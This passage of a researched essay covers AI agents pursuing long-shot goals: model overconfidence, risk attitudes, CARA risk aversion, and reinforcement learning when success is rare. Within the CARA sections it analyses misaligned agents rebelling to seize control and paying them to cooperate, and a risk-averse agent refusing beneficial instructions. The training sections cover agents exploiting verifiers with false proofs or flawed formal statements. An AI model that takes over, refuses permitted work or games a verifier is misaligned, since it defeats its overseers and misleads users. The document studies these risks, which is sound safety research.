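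Another experiment attached money to the estimates. A model received nine consecutive offers of work, each paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for an incorrect one. It could decline any offer, and it saw the results of the work it accepted. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that half were within the models' abilities, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average. They repeated this with 512 sequences of offers.

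All the models remained overconfident after repeated failures, although some learned to be more selective. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, the ideal rate, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made a profit of about zero. The models' choices were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility, given their own estimates. They lost money mainly because those estimates were too high, so a better decision rule would not have helped much.

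The last experiment used 499 software repair tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Ten models could use tools up to 70 times per task, and estimated their chance of success after each use. The estimates mostly did not improve as the models learned more about each task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, because their confidence slowly rose even on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

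These results are a warning for anyone who lets an agent decide whether to continue a long project, but the tasks tested did not have very low chances of success. When half the tasks are solvable, a model's average estimate can be at most twice the true success rate. On very hard problems, it can be too high by a much larger factor. In the running example, an agent that estimates a 2% chance when the true chance is 0.02% expects an average gain of $9,700 per attempt but actually loses an average of $200. Newer models may be better calibrated, and Barkan and colleagues think calibration could improve quickly.

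A designer can check an agent's estimates of its chance of success by recording them before each attempt and comparing them with the results. Suppose the agent gives itself a 20% chance on each of 500 problems and solves ten. The designer should then treat further estimates of 20% on similar problems as about 2%. At $300 an attempt, this check costs $150,000. Using easier problems would cost less, since successes would be more frequent and fewer attempts would be needed, but an agent that predicts its success well on easy problems may still be badly overconfident on hard ones.

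## Setting the agent's attitude to risk

An agent that estimates its chances accurately still needs an attitude to risk. A risk-neutral agent values a gamble at its expected value, a risk-averse agent values it at less, and a risk-seeking agent values it at more. An agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure amount it finds exactly as good as the gamble. A risk-neutral agent's certainty equivalent for the first attempt in the running example is $9,700.

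### The user's attitude or the developer's

To act well for a user, an agent needs to know the user's attitude to risk, as well as what the user values and how likely each outcome is. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner. Both value a meal at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a meal at a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and they have a 50% chance of getting a table. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An AI assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would make the same choice for both, and one of them would be unhappy with it.

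Gambles with the same expected value can also differ in ways that nearly everybody cares about. A coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1, a coin toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001, and a one-in-a-million lottery that wins 5,499,999 or loses 1 all have an expected value of 4.5.

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to set an agent's attitude to risk. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or tightly restricts the attitude because they want the tool to produce good outcomes. Human professions vary in the same way. A personal assistant works out with the client how to act for them, while a lawyer must also follow the standards of the profession.

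Copying a user's attitude to risk can be hard, because many people don't maximise the expected value of any utility function. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between $1 million for sure and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the sure million. He also offered them a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and most choose the gamble on $5 million. In both cases, the choice is whether to trade an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, with everything else equal, so maximising expected utility can't produce both answers. An agent acting for someone who gives both answers needs another decision rule, such as risk-weighted expected utility, or it will sometimes make choices the user wouldn't.

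### The moral proxy problem

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma asks on whose behalf an AI agent should act if it can't bear moral responsibility itself. She calls this the moral proxy problem. The agent might act for its individual user (a "low-level agent" in her terms) or for a designer or regulator (a "high-level agent"). The difference matters because a user faces a single decision, while a designer settles thousands of similar decisions at once.

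In Thoma's main example, a computer system that assigns rescue teams to accidents can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But a designer might have to set the system's policy for 100 independent choices like this. Always taking the safe option saves 100 people, while always taking the risky one saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. To the designer, the safe policy looks unreasonably cautious. Thoma concludes that a system acting as a proxy for its users may need to be risk-averse, while one acting as a proxy for its designers should be risk-neutral in each choice.

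Her argument is weaker for long shots because it depends on having enough repetitions. In another version she mentions, the chance of saving three is only 34%, so the gamble saves 1.02 people on average. After 100 choices, the risky policy still does worse than the safe one about 46% of the time, and it takes nearly 14,000 choices to bring that down to 5%. In the running example, 149 attempts are enough to make a profit very likely, but if the chance of success were 1 in a million, it would take about three million attempts to make even one success that likely.

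Thoma argues that if agents copy their users' caution, their combined results will almost certainly be worse than those of risk-neutral agents, and it seems unfair to blame the designers for that. But risk-neutral agents make choices that some users would reject, on a matter where reasonable people differ, and it seems unfair to blame the users for those choices. She therefore doubts that users and designers can simply share the responsibility.

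A designer often doesn't know the user's attitude to risk. For this case, Thoma mentions Lara Buchak's principle of choosing as the most risk-averse reasonable person would. This is sensible when a car might hit a pedestrian, but a research agent that followed it would decline most long shots, including those its user had asked for.

For research, the agent's attitude to risk should depend on who bears the losses. If only the user's money is at stake and the user understands the odds, the agent has little reason to be more cautious than the user. If a failed attempt can hurt other people, the developer should set the limit on risk, because the user's appetite for it is a poor guide.

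### Independent and correlated attempts

Thoma assumes in the calculations that the choices are independent, but choices made by copies of the same model often aren't. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm.

| | Independent agents | Perfectly correlated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 99.996% | 1% |
| Average number of successes | 10 | 10 |
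| Chance of at least one serious harm | 63% | 0.1% |
| Average number of harms | 1 | 1 |

If all the agents work on the same problem, one success is as good as ten, and a thousand independent agents are about 100 times as likely to produce one as a thousand perfectly correlated agents. The correlated agents have the same 1% chance of success as a single agent but cost a thousand times as much.

Real attempts usually lie somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can solve a problem at all, and that if it can, each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The first attempt has a 1% chance of success, as before. The chance of at least one success is 9.9% with fifty attempts and 10% with a thousand, so the last 950 add almost nothing. The record of GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős problems looks more like this example than like a series of independent attempts. Someone with money for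 a thousand attempts would probably do better to vary the models and methods, or to spread the attempts over many problems.

A user who runs one agent may accept a 0.1% chance of serious harm and will probably never see any, but a developer who releases 1,000 independent agents with the same risk should expect about one harm. On average there are ten successes for each harm, so the work is worthwhile only if ten successes do more good than one harm does damage. This ratio is the same for one agent as for a thousand, but the user of a single agent can easily overlook it. If the agents' outcomes are correlated, the developer is less likely to see any harm, but a thousand harms may happen together, which could be much worse than a thousand separate ones.

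### Constant absolute risk aversion

The agent may also have an attitude to its own gains and losses. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, Forethought, June 2026) proposes training AI agents to be risk-averse about resources under their own control, such as money and computing time. The paper's concern is misaligned agents, which have goals their developers didn't intend. Such an agent might try to seize control of the world, even with a high chance of failure, because it has little to lose.

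Paying the agent for good behaviour would give it something to lose, but a risk-neutral agent is too expensive to pay. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it will cooperate only for more than half the universe. Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which has the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the agent's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α measures how risk-averse it is. With α = 0.01, their main example, $0 has a utility of 0, $100 has 0.63 and $500 has 0.993. No amount of money has a utility of 1 or more.

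Suppose this agent has a 50% chance of gaining everything if it rebels, and will otherwise end up with nothing. Rebellion has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.5. If it cooperates, the developer promises to pay it x dollars, but the agent thinks there is only a 51% chance that the developer will keep the promise. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which is true when x is above 100 × ln(51), or $393.18. An offer of $394 is therefore enough. For an agent that discounts future payments at 10% a year, this is worth the same as a wage of about 10 cents a day.

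By the same formula, a chance p of getting everything is worth as much as a sure payment of −ln(1 − p)/α. A 50% chance is worth $69, a 1% chance about $1, and a 1 in a million chance a hundredth of a cent, so a Pascal's mugger could get very little from this agent.

The "constant" in the name means that the agent's choices don't depend on how rich it is. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome multiplies each e^(−αw) by the same factor, so the agent ranks its options the same way. It doesn't take more risk as it saves its wages, and a trainer can tell whether it has chosen correctly without knowing how much money it thinks it has.

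The scheme works only if the agent thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If it is 99% sure that a rebellion would succeed and 98% sure of being paid, no offer is large enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and expect the scheme to help mainly with earlier, weaker systems. They also warn against making α too large. An agent with α = 0.1 would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

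### A cautious agent and a user's long shot

An agent with α = 0.01 would be useless for research if it applied the same attitude to risk when spending its budget. It would value the 2% attempt in the running example at minus $298, because it would pay only about $2 for a 2% chance of a prize of any size. A smaller α makes the agent more willing to take risks but also raises the payment needed for its cooperation. The table shows this for the same case of a 51% chance of payment and a 50% chance of takeover.

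| α | Certainty equivalent of the 2% attempt | Payment needed for cooperation | Equivalent daily wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −$298 | $394 | 11 cents |
| 0.00005 | $104 | about $79,000 | $22 |
| 0.000001 | $7,600 | about $3.9 million | about $1,100 |

An agent can have one attitude to risk with its own money and another with the user's, so a developer doesn't have to compromise in this way. Thornley and MacAskill compare the agent to a hedge fund trader who is cautious with personal wealth but receives bonuses designed to make them closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money.

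To get the same result from an agent with α = 0.01, the developer can choose payments that make the agent's utility rise linearly with the user's profit. In the running example, the developer could pay the agent nothing for a failed attempt, 3 cents for declining, and $69.31 for a solution. These payments have utilities of 0, 0.0003 and 0.5. Trying has an expected utility of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, which is more than the 0.0003 from declining, so the agent tries. It would stop trying if its chance of success fell below 0.0003/0.5 = 0.06%, which is also the break-even point for a risk-neutral user.

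The developer has to know the value of each result to set these payments, and needs a reliable way to detect success. The agent earns $69.31 for anything the verifier accepts, so it has a reason to produce a false proof if the verifier would accept one. For work that nobody can check yet, Thornley and MacAskill suggest promising to pay once somebody can check it. That makes the agent's trust in the developer even more important.

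### Objections and replies

CARA limits how much utility gains can add but not how much losses can subtract, and this causes the worst problems. A chance q of losing more than about ln(1/q)/α outweighs any possible gain. With α = 0.01, a 1 in 100 million chance of losing $1,850 is enough, as is a 1 in a trillion chance of losing $2,800. The agent ignores tiny chances of enormous gains but may base every decision on avoiding a tiny chance of a modest loss.

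Thornley and MacAskill discuss this danger for an agent that cares about human welfare in this way. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because the instruction adds a minute risk of catastrophe. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. They reply that the agent values making a catastrophe slightly less bad almost as much as preventing it, and that it can use its wages to make one slightly less bad. If it is more than 90% sure that it would be paid and could spend the money even in a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that raise the risk of catastrophe about tenfold. But when the original risk is very low, an instruction could raise it a thousandfold, and the agent would then have to be more than 99.9% sure. Thornley and MacAskill admit that this leaves part of the problem unsolved, and advise developers not to combine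 CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

Another objection is that an intelligent agent would reason its way out of preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill answer that the preference is strange but consistent. CARA meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions, so it is not open to the usual money pumps. The agent also would not change its mind if it, or its copies, were going to face the same choice many times. For a CARA agent, the certainty equivalent of a set of independent gambles is the sum of their separate certainty equivalents, so if it dislikes each gamble separately, it also dislikes all of them together.

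This consistency reassures a developer who fears rebellion, but it would be disastrous in an agent managing a research budget. A thousand independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, have an expected profit of $9.7 million and lose money only if all of them fail, a chance of less than 2 in a billion. An agent with α = 0.01 values the set at minus $298,000 and refuses it. Thoma's argument from repetition would never change its decision. This attitude to risk makes sense only for the agent's own resources, and the developer must make sure the agent knows which resources those are.

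Someone else might also try to buy the agent's services. If the agent thinks a stranger is at most 50% likely to keep an offer, it will prefer a 51% chance of $394 from the developer, even if the stranger offers the whole universe. This defence depends on the developer's reputation, so developers weaken it if they make false promises to their agents during tests.

Whether training on small gambles affects choices about enormous ones is the hardest thing to establish. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training agents on prizes below $1,000 and testing them on prizes of up to $100,000. Success would be encouraging, but the stakes are much higher in a real chance to take over the world, and nobody can safely offer an agent that chance as a test.

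### Character training for risk aversion

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to produce CARA in two Qwen and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, by giving them a written character. Each character description, or constitution, had 8 to 13 first-person statements. The statements describe a model that values its own resources by a CARA function with α = 0.01 but accepts good bets that carry a tiny chance of loss, and that follows the user's attitude to risk when it acts with the user's resources.

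The researchers wrote 12 versions of this constitution. They varied the number of worked examples, whether the text included values of the utility function, and whether it described an identity ("I am risk-averse") or a procedure to follow. They used a frozen copy of the model, given the constitution, as a teacher. The student, which never saw the constitution, answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty, and training moved its word choices towards the teacher's. The researchers kept menus of gambles with numerical probabilities only for the test.

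One test question shows how extreme the target is. An agent with $70,000 chooses between two gambles. The first has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything. The second has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. The correct answer for α = 0.01 is the first gamble, although its expected gain is about $14,000 and the second's is about $679,000. A high score on this benchmark shows that the training worked, but it doesn't mean the model would manage research funds sensibly.

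On the menus of gambles, the character-trained models were competitive with models trained directly on questions of that type. The Gemma students came close to their teachers, while the Qwen students improved much less. The amount of training mattered more than most details of the constitution. Descriptions of an identity worked better than procedures on all four models, and extra worked examples usually made the results worse.

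Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format of the questions, for example by hiding the choice in a larger task, having the model act through a tool, or replacing the probabilities with words. On four kinds of altered question, the best Qwen students chose the CARA option 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for the models trained directly on the menus. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The comparison somewhat favours character training because the researchers chose the best of 12 students for each model but trained each alternative only once.

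A fifth kind of question checked whether the students would still take a favourable gamble. The larger Gemma student failed every question of this kind. It had learned to avoid risk in general instead of weighing it. A long-shot agent with that habit would give up on attempts it should make. The Gemma students also applied their caution strongly to computing time, but less strongly to saving lives and to a user's money. The weaker caution with a user's money may be a good sign, since the constitution reserves the agent's caution for its own resources.

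Three control constitutions helped separate the effects of a constitution's content from those of the training method. One described a risk-neutral character, another a risk-seeking one, and the third someone who looks after a small-town mineral collection. The Qwen students became less decisive when comparing unrelated concepts, but the controls did too, so the training method is the more likely cause. General knowledge hardly changed.

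The most consistent side effect was that all four models became more likely to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later. This could lead an agent whose goal may take months to settle for quick partial results, although Dhoot and colleagues didn't test that. They advise against using such training as a safety measure until researchers understand its side effects.

### Developers' written rules

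Thornley and MacAskill also recommend that developers state the attitude to risk they want in the documents that describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. They loosely describe the aim of both documents as constrained instruction-following, which they think suits a risk-averse agent much better than maximising welfare would.

Anthropic takes something close to Thoma's high-level view in the constitution it published in January 2026. It asks its model Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message, and to choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them. Anthropic writes that some tasks are dangerous enough for Claude to refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse the result. It also notes that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so their mistakes compound. When Claude works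 autonomously, Anthropic wants it to take special care with destructive actions, and considers the moment before such an action the best time to pause for human confirmation.

OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025 puts more weight on scope. It requires an autonomous agent to stay within limits agreed with the user or developer, which cover the subgoals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause (including spending), and when it must stop to ask. It also forbids OpenAI's models to accumulate resources as a goal of their own. This is stricter than the proposal by Thornley and MacAskill, who accept that an agent may want resources and try to limit how much it will risk to get them.

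Neither version sets a numerical attitude to risk. A user who wants an agent to spend $300 on a 2% chance, or to refuse, has to put that in the instructions.

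## Rewarding and training an agent that rarely succeeds

Developers can instruct an agent to accept a 2% chance of success, but instructions do little to raise that chance to 3%. To raise it, developers mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times, a verifier scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works well when a fair share of attempts succeed. When few do, the model has little success to learn from, and many of its apparent successes may be failures that the verifier scored wrongly.

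### False successes

Suppose an agent solves a problem in 0.1% of its attempts. The verifier passes every correct solution, but it also passes 1% of the wrong ones. In a million attempts, it passes 1,000 correct solutions and 9,990 wrong ones, so only 9% of the passes are real. In general, if the chance of success is p and the verifier passes a share f of the failures, the share of real passes is

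p / (p + (1 − p)f).

When the agent solves a task half the time, 99% of the solutions that the same verifier passes are correct, compared with 67% at the running example's 2% success rate. When success is rare, the verifier's rate of passing wrong solutions has to be small compared with the agent's chance of success. If that chance is 0.1%, the verifier can pass only about one in 9,000 wrong solutions for 90% of the solutions it passes to be correct.

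If a laboratory announces every result that such a verifier passes, most of its announcements will be wrong. In 64 attempts, there is a 47% chance of at least one false pass and a 6% chance of a real success. Checking each pass with a second, equally accurate verifier would raise the share of passes that are real successes to 91%, provided the two verifiers make their mistakes independently. Two language models acting as judges may well accept the same plausible but wrong step, in which case the second check adds little.

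The effect on training depends on whether the verifier's errors are random. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier by the share of wrong answers it accepts, f, and the share of correct answers it rejects, m. If the errors are random, the average reward is f + (1 − f − m)p, where p is the share of answers that are correct. This still rises with p, so training pushes the model in the right direction on average, although in the example it reinforces ten wrong solutions for every correct one. Cai and colleagues report that two corrections for verifier errors both improved training, with artificial noise and with real verifiers. These corrections adjust the average reward but don't identify which accepted answers are correct.

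Systematic errors do more damage. Suppose one recognisable kind of flawed proof makes up 1% of attempts and always passes, while correct proofs make up 0.1%. Training in its simplest form raises the probability of everything that passes by the same factor. By the time nearly all attempts pass, 91% of them are the flawed proof and 9% are correct. The measured success rate has risen from 1.1% to almost 100%, and the true one from 0.1% to 9%. Real training could easily end up worse, because the model produces the flawed proof ten times as often as a correct one and may settle on it before finding a correct one.

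Formal proof checking removes most of these errors, because an argument with a gap fails however persuasive it is. But a checker such as Comparator only establishes that the formal statement is true, and the person who writes that statement can get it wrong. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version leaves out "greater than 2", an agent can disprove it with the number 2. Lean also has conventions that surprise newcomers, such as subtracting 5 from 3 giving 0 when both are natural numbers. A mistake in the statement is a systematic error, and an agent that makes thousands of attempts has a good chance of finding it. A mathematician should therefore read the formal statement before training starts, and be suspicious of any very short proof.

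A proof checker also rejects correct arguments that the agent has not managed to formalise, and it doesn't assess whether a result is new or interesting. Many long-shot goals, such as curing a disease, have no comparable checker.

### Partial credit

Designers can give a model more to learn from by rewarding partial results. In programming tasks, for example, the reward is often the share of tests that a program passes.

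This can replace the long-shot goal with an easier one, like the special case in plan C of the running example, which the agent solves 90% of the time. Suppose a full solution earns a reward of 1 and has a 0.1% chance of success. If the agent can pursue either the full solution or the special case in each attempt, but not both, a reward of 0.0012 for the special case gives it the higher expected reward. The change is hard to undo later, because an agent that always pursues the special case stops producing the rare full solutions it would need to learn from. Partial scores can also be misleading, since a program that answers "no" to every input might pass 95% of the tests for a rare property without being any closer to detecting it.

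Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safer form of partial credit in 1999. The designer scores each state by how promising it looks, rewards the agent for every increase in the score, penalizes it for every decrease, and cancels any remaining credit at the end. These adjustments add up to the same total over an attempt whatever the agent does, so they can't make the special case more attractive than the full solution. They help only training methods that learn from individual steps, because a method that uses only the total reward learns nothing new from them.

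Good scores for individual steps are hard to get. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on FrozenLake, a small game about crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole. A computer can calculate the exact value of every move, and rewards based on those values made the agent much more reliable when it had few moves. On BFCL, a benchmark of tool use, no such values exist, and methods with more detailed rewards did about as well as one that rewarded only the outcome. An open research problem is more like the tool-use benchmark, because nobody knows how much a promising lemma helps until somebody finishes the proof.

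### Average reward and rare success

A common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a group of 64 attempts has a 1 − 0.999^64 chance, or about 6%, of containing at least one success. The model learns nothing from the other 94% of groups, which still use computing time. If the chance is 1 in a million, a single success takes more than 15,000 groups on average.

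Average reward also favours problems that the model can already solve. Raising the success rate from 0% to 10% on a hard problem adds as much reward as raising it from 90% to 100% on an easy one. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) points out that the improvement on the easy problem is often much easier to get, because the model only has to be more consistent in using a method it already knows. *POPE* (2026) calls the resulting competition between solved and unsolved problems "ray interference".

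The choice of training problems therefore also matters. According to *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026), training a model with many attempts at easy problems can lower its chance of solving other problems within several tries. The model learns templates that almost always solve familiar problems but hardly ever solve others. Training on hard problems raised success more evenly.

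### Rewarding the best of k attempts

Someone who pays for 64 attempts at an open problem usually needs only one of them to succeed. Training can reflect this by rewarding the group for its best attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers call this quantity pass@k. Its slope, which measures how much a small increase in p is worth, is

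k(1 − p)^(k−1).

The slope is k(1 − p)^(k−1) because any of the k attempts could be the one that succeeds, and a success makes a difference only if the other k − 1 attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(k−1). Average reward is p, so its slope is always 1.

| Chance of success per attempt | Slope for the best of 64 | Chance that 64 attempts contain a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 63.6 | 0.6% |
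| 0.1% | 60.1 | 6.2% |
| 1% | 34.0 | 47% |
| 10% | 0.08 | 99.9% |
| 50% | almost 0 | almost 100% |

Best-of-64 training puts more weight than average-reward training on problems with a success rate below about 6.4%, and less on all the others. It still needs some successes to learn from, and at a success rate of 0.1%, 94% of the model's groups of attempts contain none. The model does learn much more from the successes that occur than it would with average reward.

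Training often also penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. Matrenok and colleagues proved that, with this penalty, best-of-k training is equivalent to ordinary training with each problem's reward multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the success rate at the end of training. They use a penalty strength of 0.5 as an illustration. At that strength, their equation shows a problem with a starting success rate of 0.1% reaching 0.7% with average reward and 14% with best-of-4. A problem that starts at 50% reaches 88% with average reward and 61% with best-of-4. These are the best possible results of training, which a real model may not reach.

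The equivalence also reduces the computation needed for training. A developer can estimate each problem's starting success rate once, calculate the multiplier and then train with one new attempt per problem instead of k. In experiments by Matrenok and colleagues, this matched a method that needed at least k attempts, and the initial estimates added at most 5% to the training time. When success is very rare, these estimates are rough, because 64 test attempts at a problem with a 0.1% success rate will usually all fail.

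### Risk-seeking policy gradients

Training on the best results predates its use with language models. In *Deep symbolic regression*, Petersen and Mundhenk (2019) trained a neural network to find a formula that fits a set of data. Because the user keeps only the best formula, they developed a "risk-seeking policy gradient", which optimises the best results instead of the average. They report that this method recovered exact formulas more often than several others, including Eureqa, which they considered the gold standard.

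*Reinforcement Learning Based Symbolic Regression for Load Modeling* (2025) explains the method and applies it to models of electrical load. The designer picks a fraction ε, and the network learns only from the attempts whose rewards are in the top ε. If ε is 5% and the network writes 1,000 formulas, it learns from the best 50, weighting each by how far its reward exceeds the cutoff for the top 5%.

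The method suits problems where attempts can be better or worse by degrees. If the reward is only 0 or 1 and fewer than 5% of attempts succeed, the level is 0 and the model learns from its successes much as it would with average reward. If more than 5% succeed, the level is 1, no attempt exceeds it, and learning stops. The method therefore stops training the model on easy problems, but it gives no rare success more weight than another.

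### Pass@K Policy Optimization

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) presents a way to train language models on the best of k attempts. The model makes n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, and the method averages over every possible group of k attempts. An attempt gets credit for each group that contains it and has at least one success. Failed attempts therefore get some credit too, and what the model learns depends on the difference between the credit for successes and the credit for failures.

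Suppose n is 16 and k is 8. If one attempt succeeds, it gets a credit of 0.5 and each failure gets 0.23, so the model learns a lot from the success. If eight attempts succeed, each success still gets 0.5 but each failure gets 0.4999, so the model learns almost nothing. With average reward, each success gets 0.0625 and each failure gets 0 in both cases.

Walder and Karkhanis tested the method with two small models on an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. They trained the models on 80% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest.

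| Model and objective | Training puzzles solved at least once | Test puzzles, one attempt | Test puzzles, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, average reward | 12% | 2% | 8% |
| Gemma2-9B, best of 8 | 84% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama3.1-8B, average reward | 22% | 3% | 8% |
| Llama3.1-8B, best of 8 | 89% | 30% | 43% |

Best-of-8 training improved even single-attempt results, because training on average reward had stalled. Rewarding the model for varied output, a common alternative, brought the share of training puzzles solved at least once to only 25% and 28%.

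When ordinary training already works, best-of-8 training can slightly reduce the success rate for a single attempt. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, it lowered Gemma2-9B's success rate for one attempt from 22.2% to 20.7%, but raised it for 16 attempts from 42.6% to 48.4%. Walder and Karkhanis avoided the single-attempt loss in one experiment by training on the best of 8 for the first 1,500 steps and on average reward after that.

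They generally got the best results for a given number of attempts when they trained with k set to that number. A laboratory that plans to spend $5,000 on one problem at $300 an attempt can afford 16 attempts, so k = 16 is a sensible choice. A user who will make only one attempt has little reason to prefer a k above 1, unless ordinary training has stalled.

### Discovery at test time

Most training aims to make a model good at many future problems. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on the single problem they wanted to solve. They kept only the best solution and discarded the model, so they could accept a low average reward as long as one attempt beat the best known result.

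Their training objective gives extra weight to high rewards. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes it, for attempts from a given starting point, as

(1/β) × log of the average of e^(βR),

where R is the reward and β controls how much the highest rewards count. As β approaches 0 this becomes the average reward, and as β grows it approaches the maximum. It is also the certainty equivalent of an agent with constant absolute risk aversion, with α replaced by −β, so the model is risk-seeking to the same degree at every level of reward. Consider a 1% chance of a reward of 1, and otherwise nothing. With β = 1 the objective values this at 0.017, and with β = 10 at 0.54, so a model with β = 10 would prefer the gamble to a sure 0.5.

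Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that no single β worked well on all problems, so their method recalculates β for each group of attempts. It sets β so that the weights are as uneven as they would be if half the attempts shared all the weight. No β can do this if every attempt has the same reward.

The open model gpt-oss-120b made 25,600 attempts at each problem, at a cost of about $500. Most attempts started from an earlier solution. The selection rule favoured solutions that had already led to a high maximum reward and gave a bonus to those the model had rarely tried.

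One of the problems, posed by Erdős in 1955, is how evenly the differences between two halves of the numbers from 1 to 2n can be spread, and progress means proving a lower upper bound. The best human bound was 0.380927, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches with a fixed language model, had reached 0.380924. The new method reached 0.380876. But 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training reached 0.380906, so repetition alone accounts for more than a third of the improvement on AlphaEvolve. In a graphics-chip competition, the method produced a program that ran in 1,161 microseconds, while the fastest human program took 1,371. It would also have narrowly won two past programming contests. It fell short of the best known result on another mathematical inequality, only matched existing results on packing circles into a square, and did not clearly beat the best human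 program in another chip competition.

The researchers then reran the graphics-chip task with parts of the method removed. They measured these times themselves, so the full method's time differs slightly from its official one.

| Method | Fastest program, microseconds |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Average reward instead of the objective above | 1,986 |
| Earlier solutions reused, no training | 2,061 |
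| Training, but every attempt starts from scratch | 5,274 |
| Independent attempts, no training | 5,352 |

Training to maximise average reward was hardly better than not training, which supports the case for emphasising the best results. But the objective that does this was useful only when combined with earlier solutions. These results come from one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

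*CURIO* (2026) warns that a larger β may also make a model less likely to explore directions that look poor now but would lead to better results later. It therefore adds a reward for attempts whose effects are hard for the model to predict.

Outside experts' reviews of the solutions show how much depends on the verifier. A mathematician thought the new bounds were easy to confirm by calculation. The organisers of the chip competition noted that the winning program stores some numbers at low precision, which the rules allow but which could cause errors in larger workloads. A biologist warned that a better score on a benchmark for cleaning up genetic data might not lead to new biological insights.

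The method needs rewards that vary by degrees. Every problem it was applied to had a score that the model could improve a little at a time. A conjecture that is either proved or not provides no reward to learn from until the first success, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues name such problems as the most important direction for future work.

### Whether training narrows what a model can find

Training on average reward might raise the chance of success on the first attempt while reducing the number of problems a model can solve in many attempts, which would be a bad trade for a low-probability goal. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) tested this by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Trained models did better with few attempts, but their untrained versions overtook them with many. The paper concluded that training mostly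 increases how often a model produces solutions it could already find.

*Flat-RLVR* (2026) gives a more detailed count for a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with 256 attempts per problem. Averaged over five benchmarks, training with GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the original model had solved and gained 5.4% that it had not. The net loss is too small to mean much. Three of the benchmarks are editions of the AIME competition, which has 30 problems a year, so a single problem moves a score by 3.3 points. Luck also affects the counts, since a model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in only about half of all sets of 256 attempts.

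False successes also affect these comparisons. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one in 64% of sets of 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess at random, but a correct final answer after a thousand tries is still weak evidence of a correct solution. For this reason, Yue and colleagues checked some of the math solutions by hand and also used programming tasks, which are much harder to pass by guessing.

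*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Liu assumes that a language model has the same fixed set of strategies for every problem, and that training can only change how often it uses each one. Using one strategy more often therefore means using another less. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any gain in average success makes the model less likely to solve at least one problem.

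For example, suppose one strategy always solves 60% of the problems and another always solves a different 10%. A model that uses them equally often solves 35% of the problems on one attempt and almost exactly 70% within 20 attempts. If training makes it use the first strategy 99% of the time, it solves 59.5% on one attempt but only 62% within 20.

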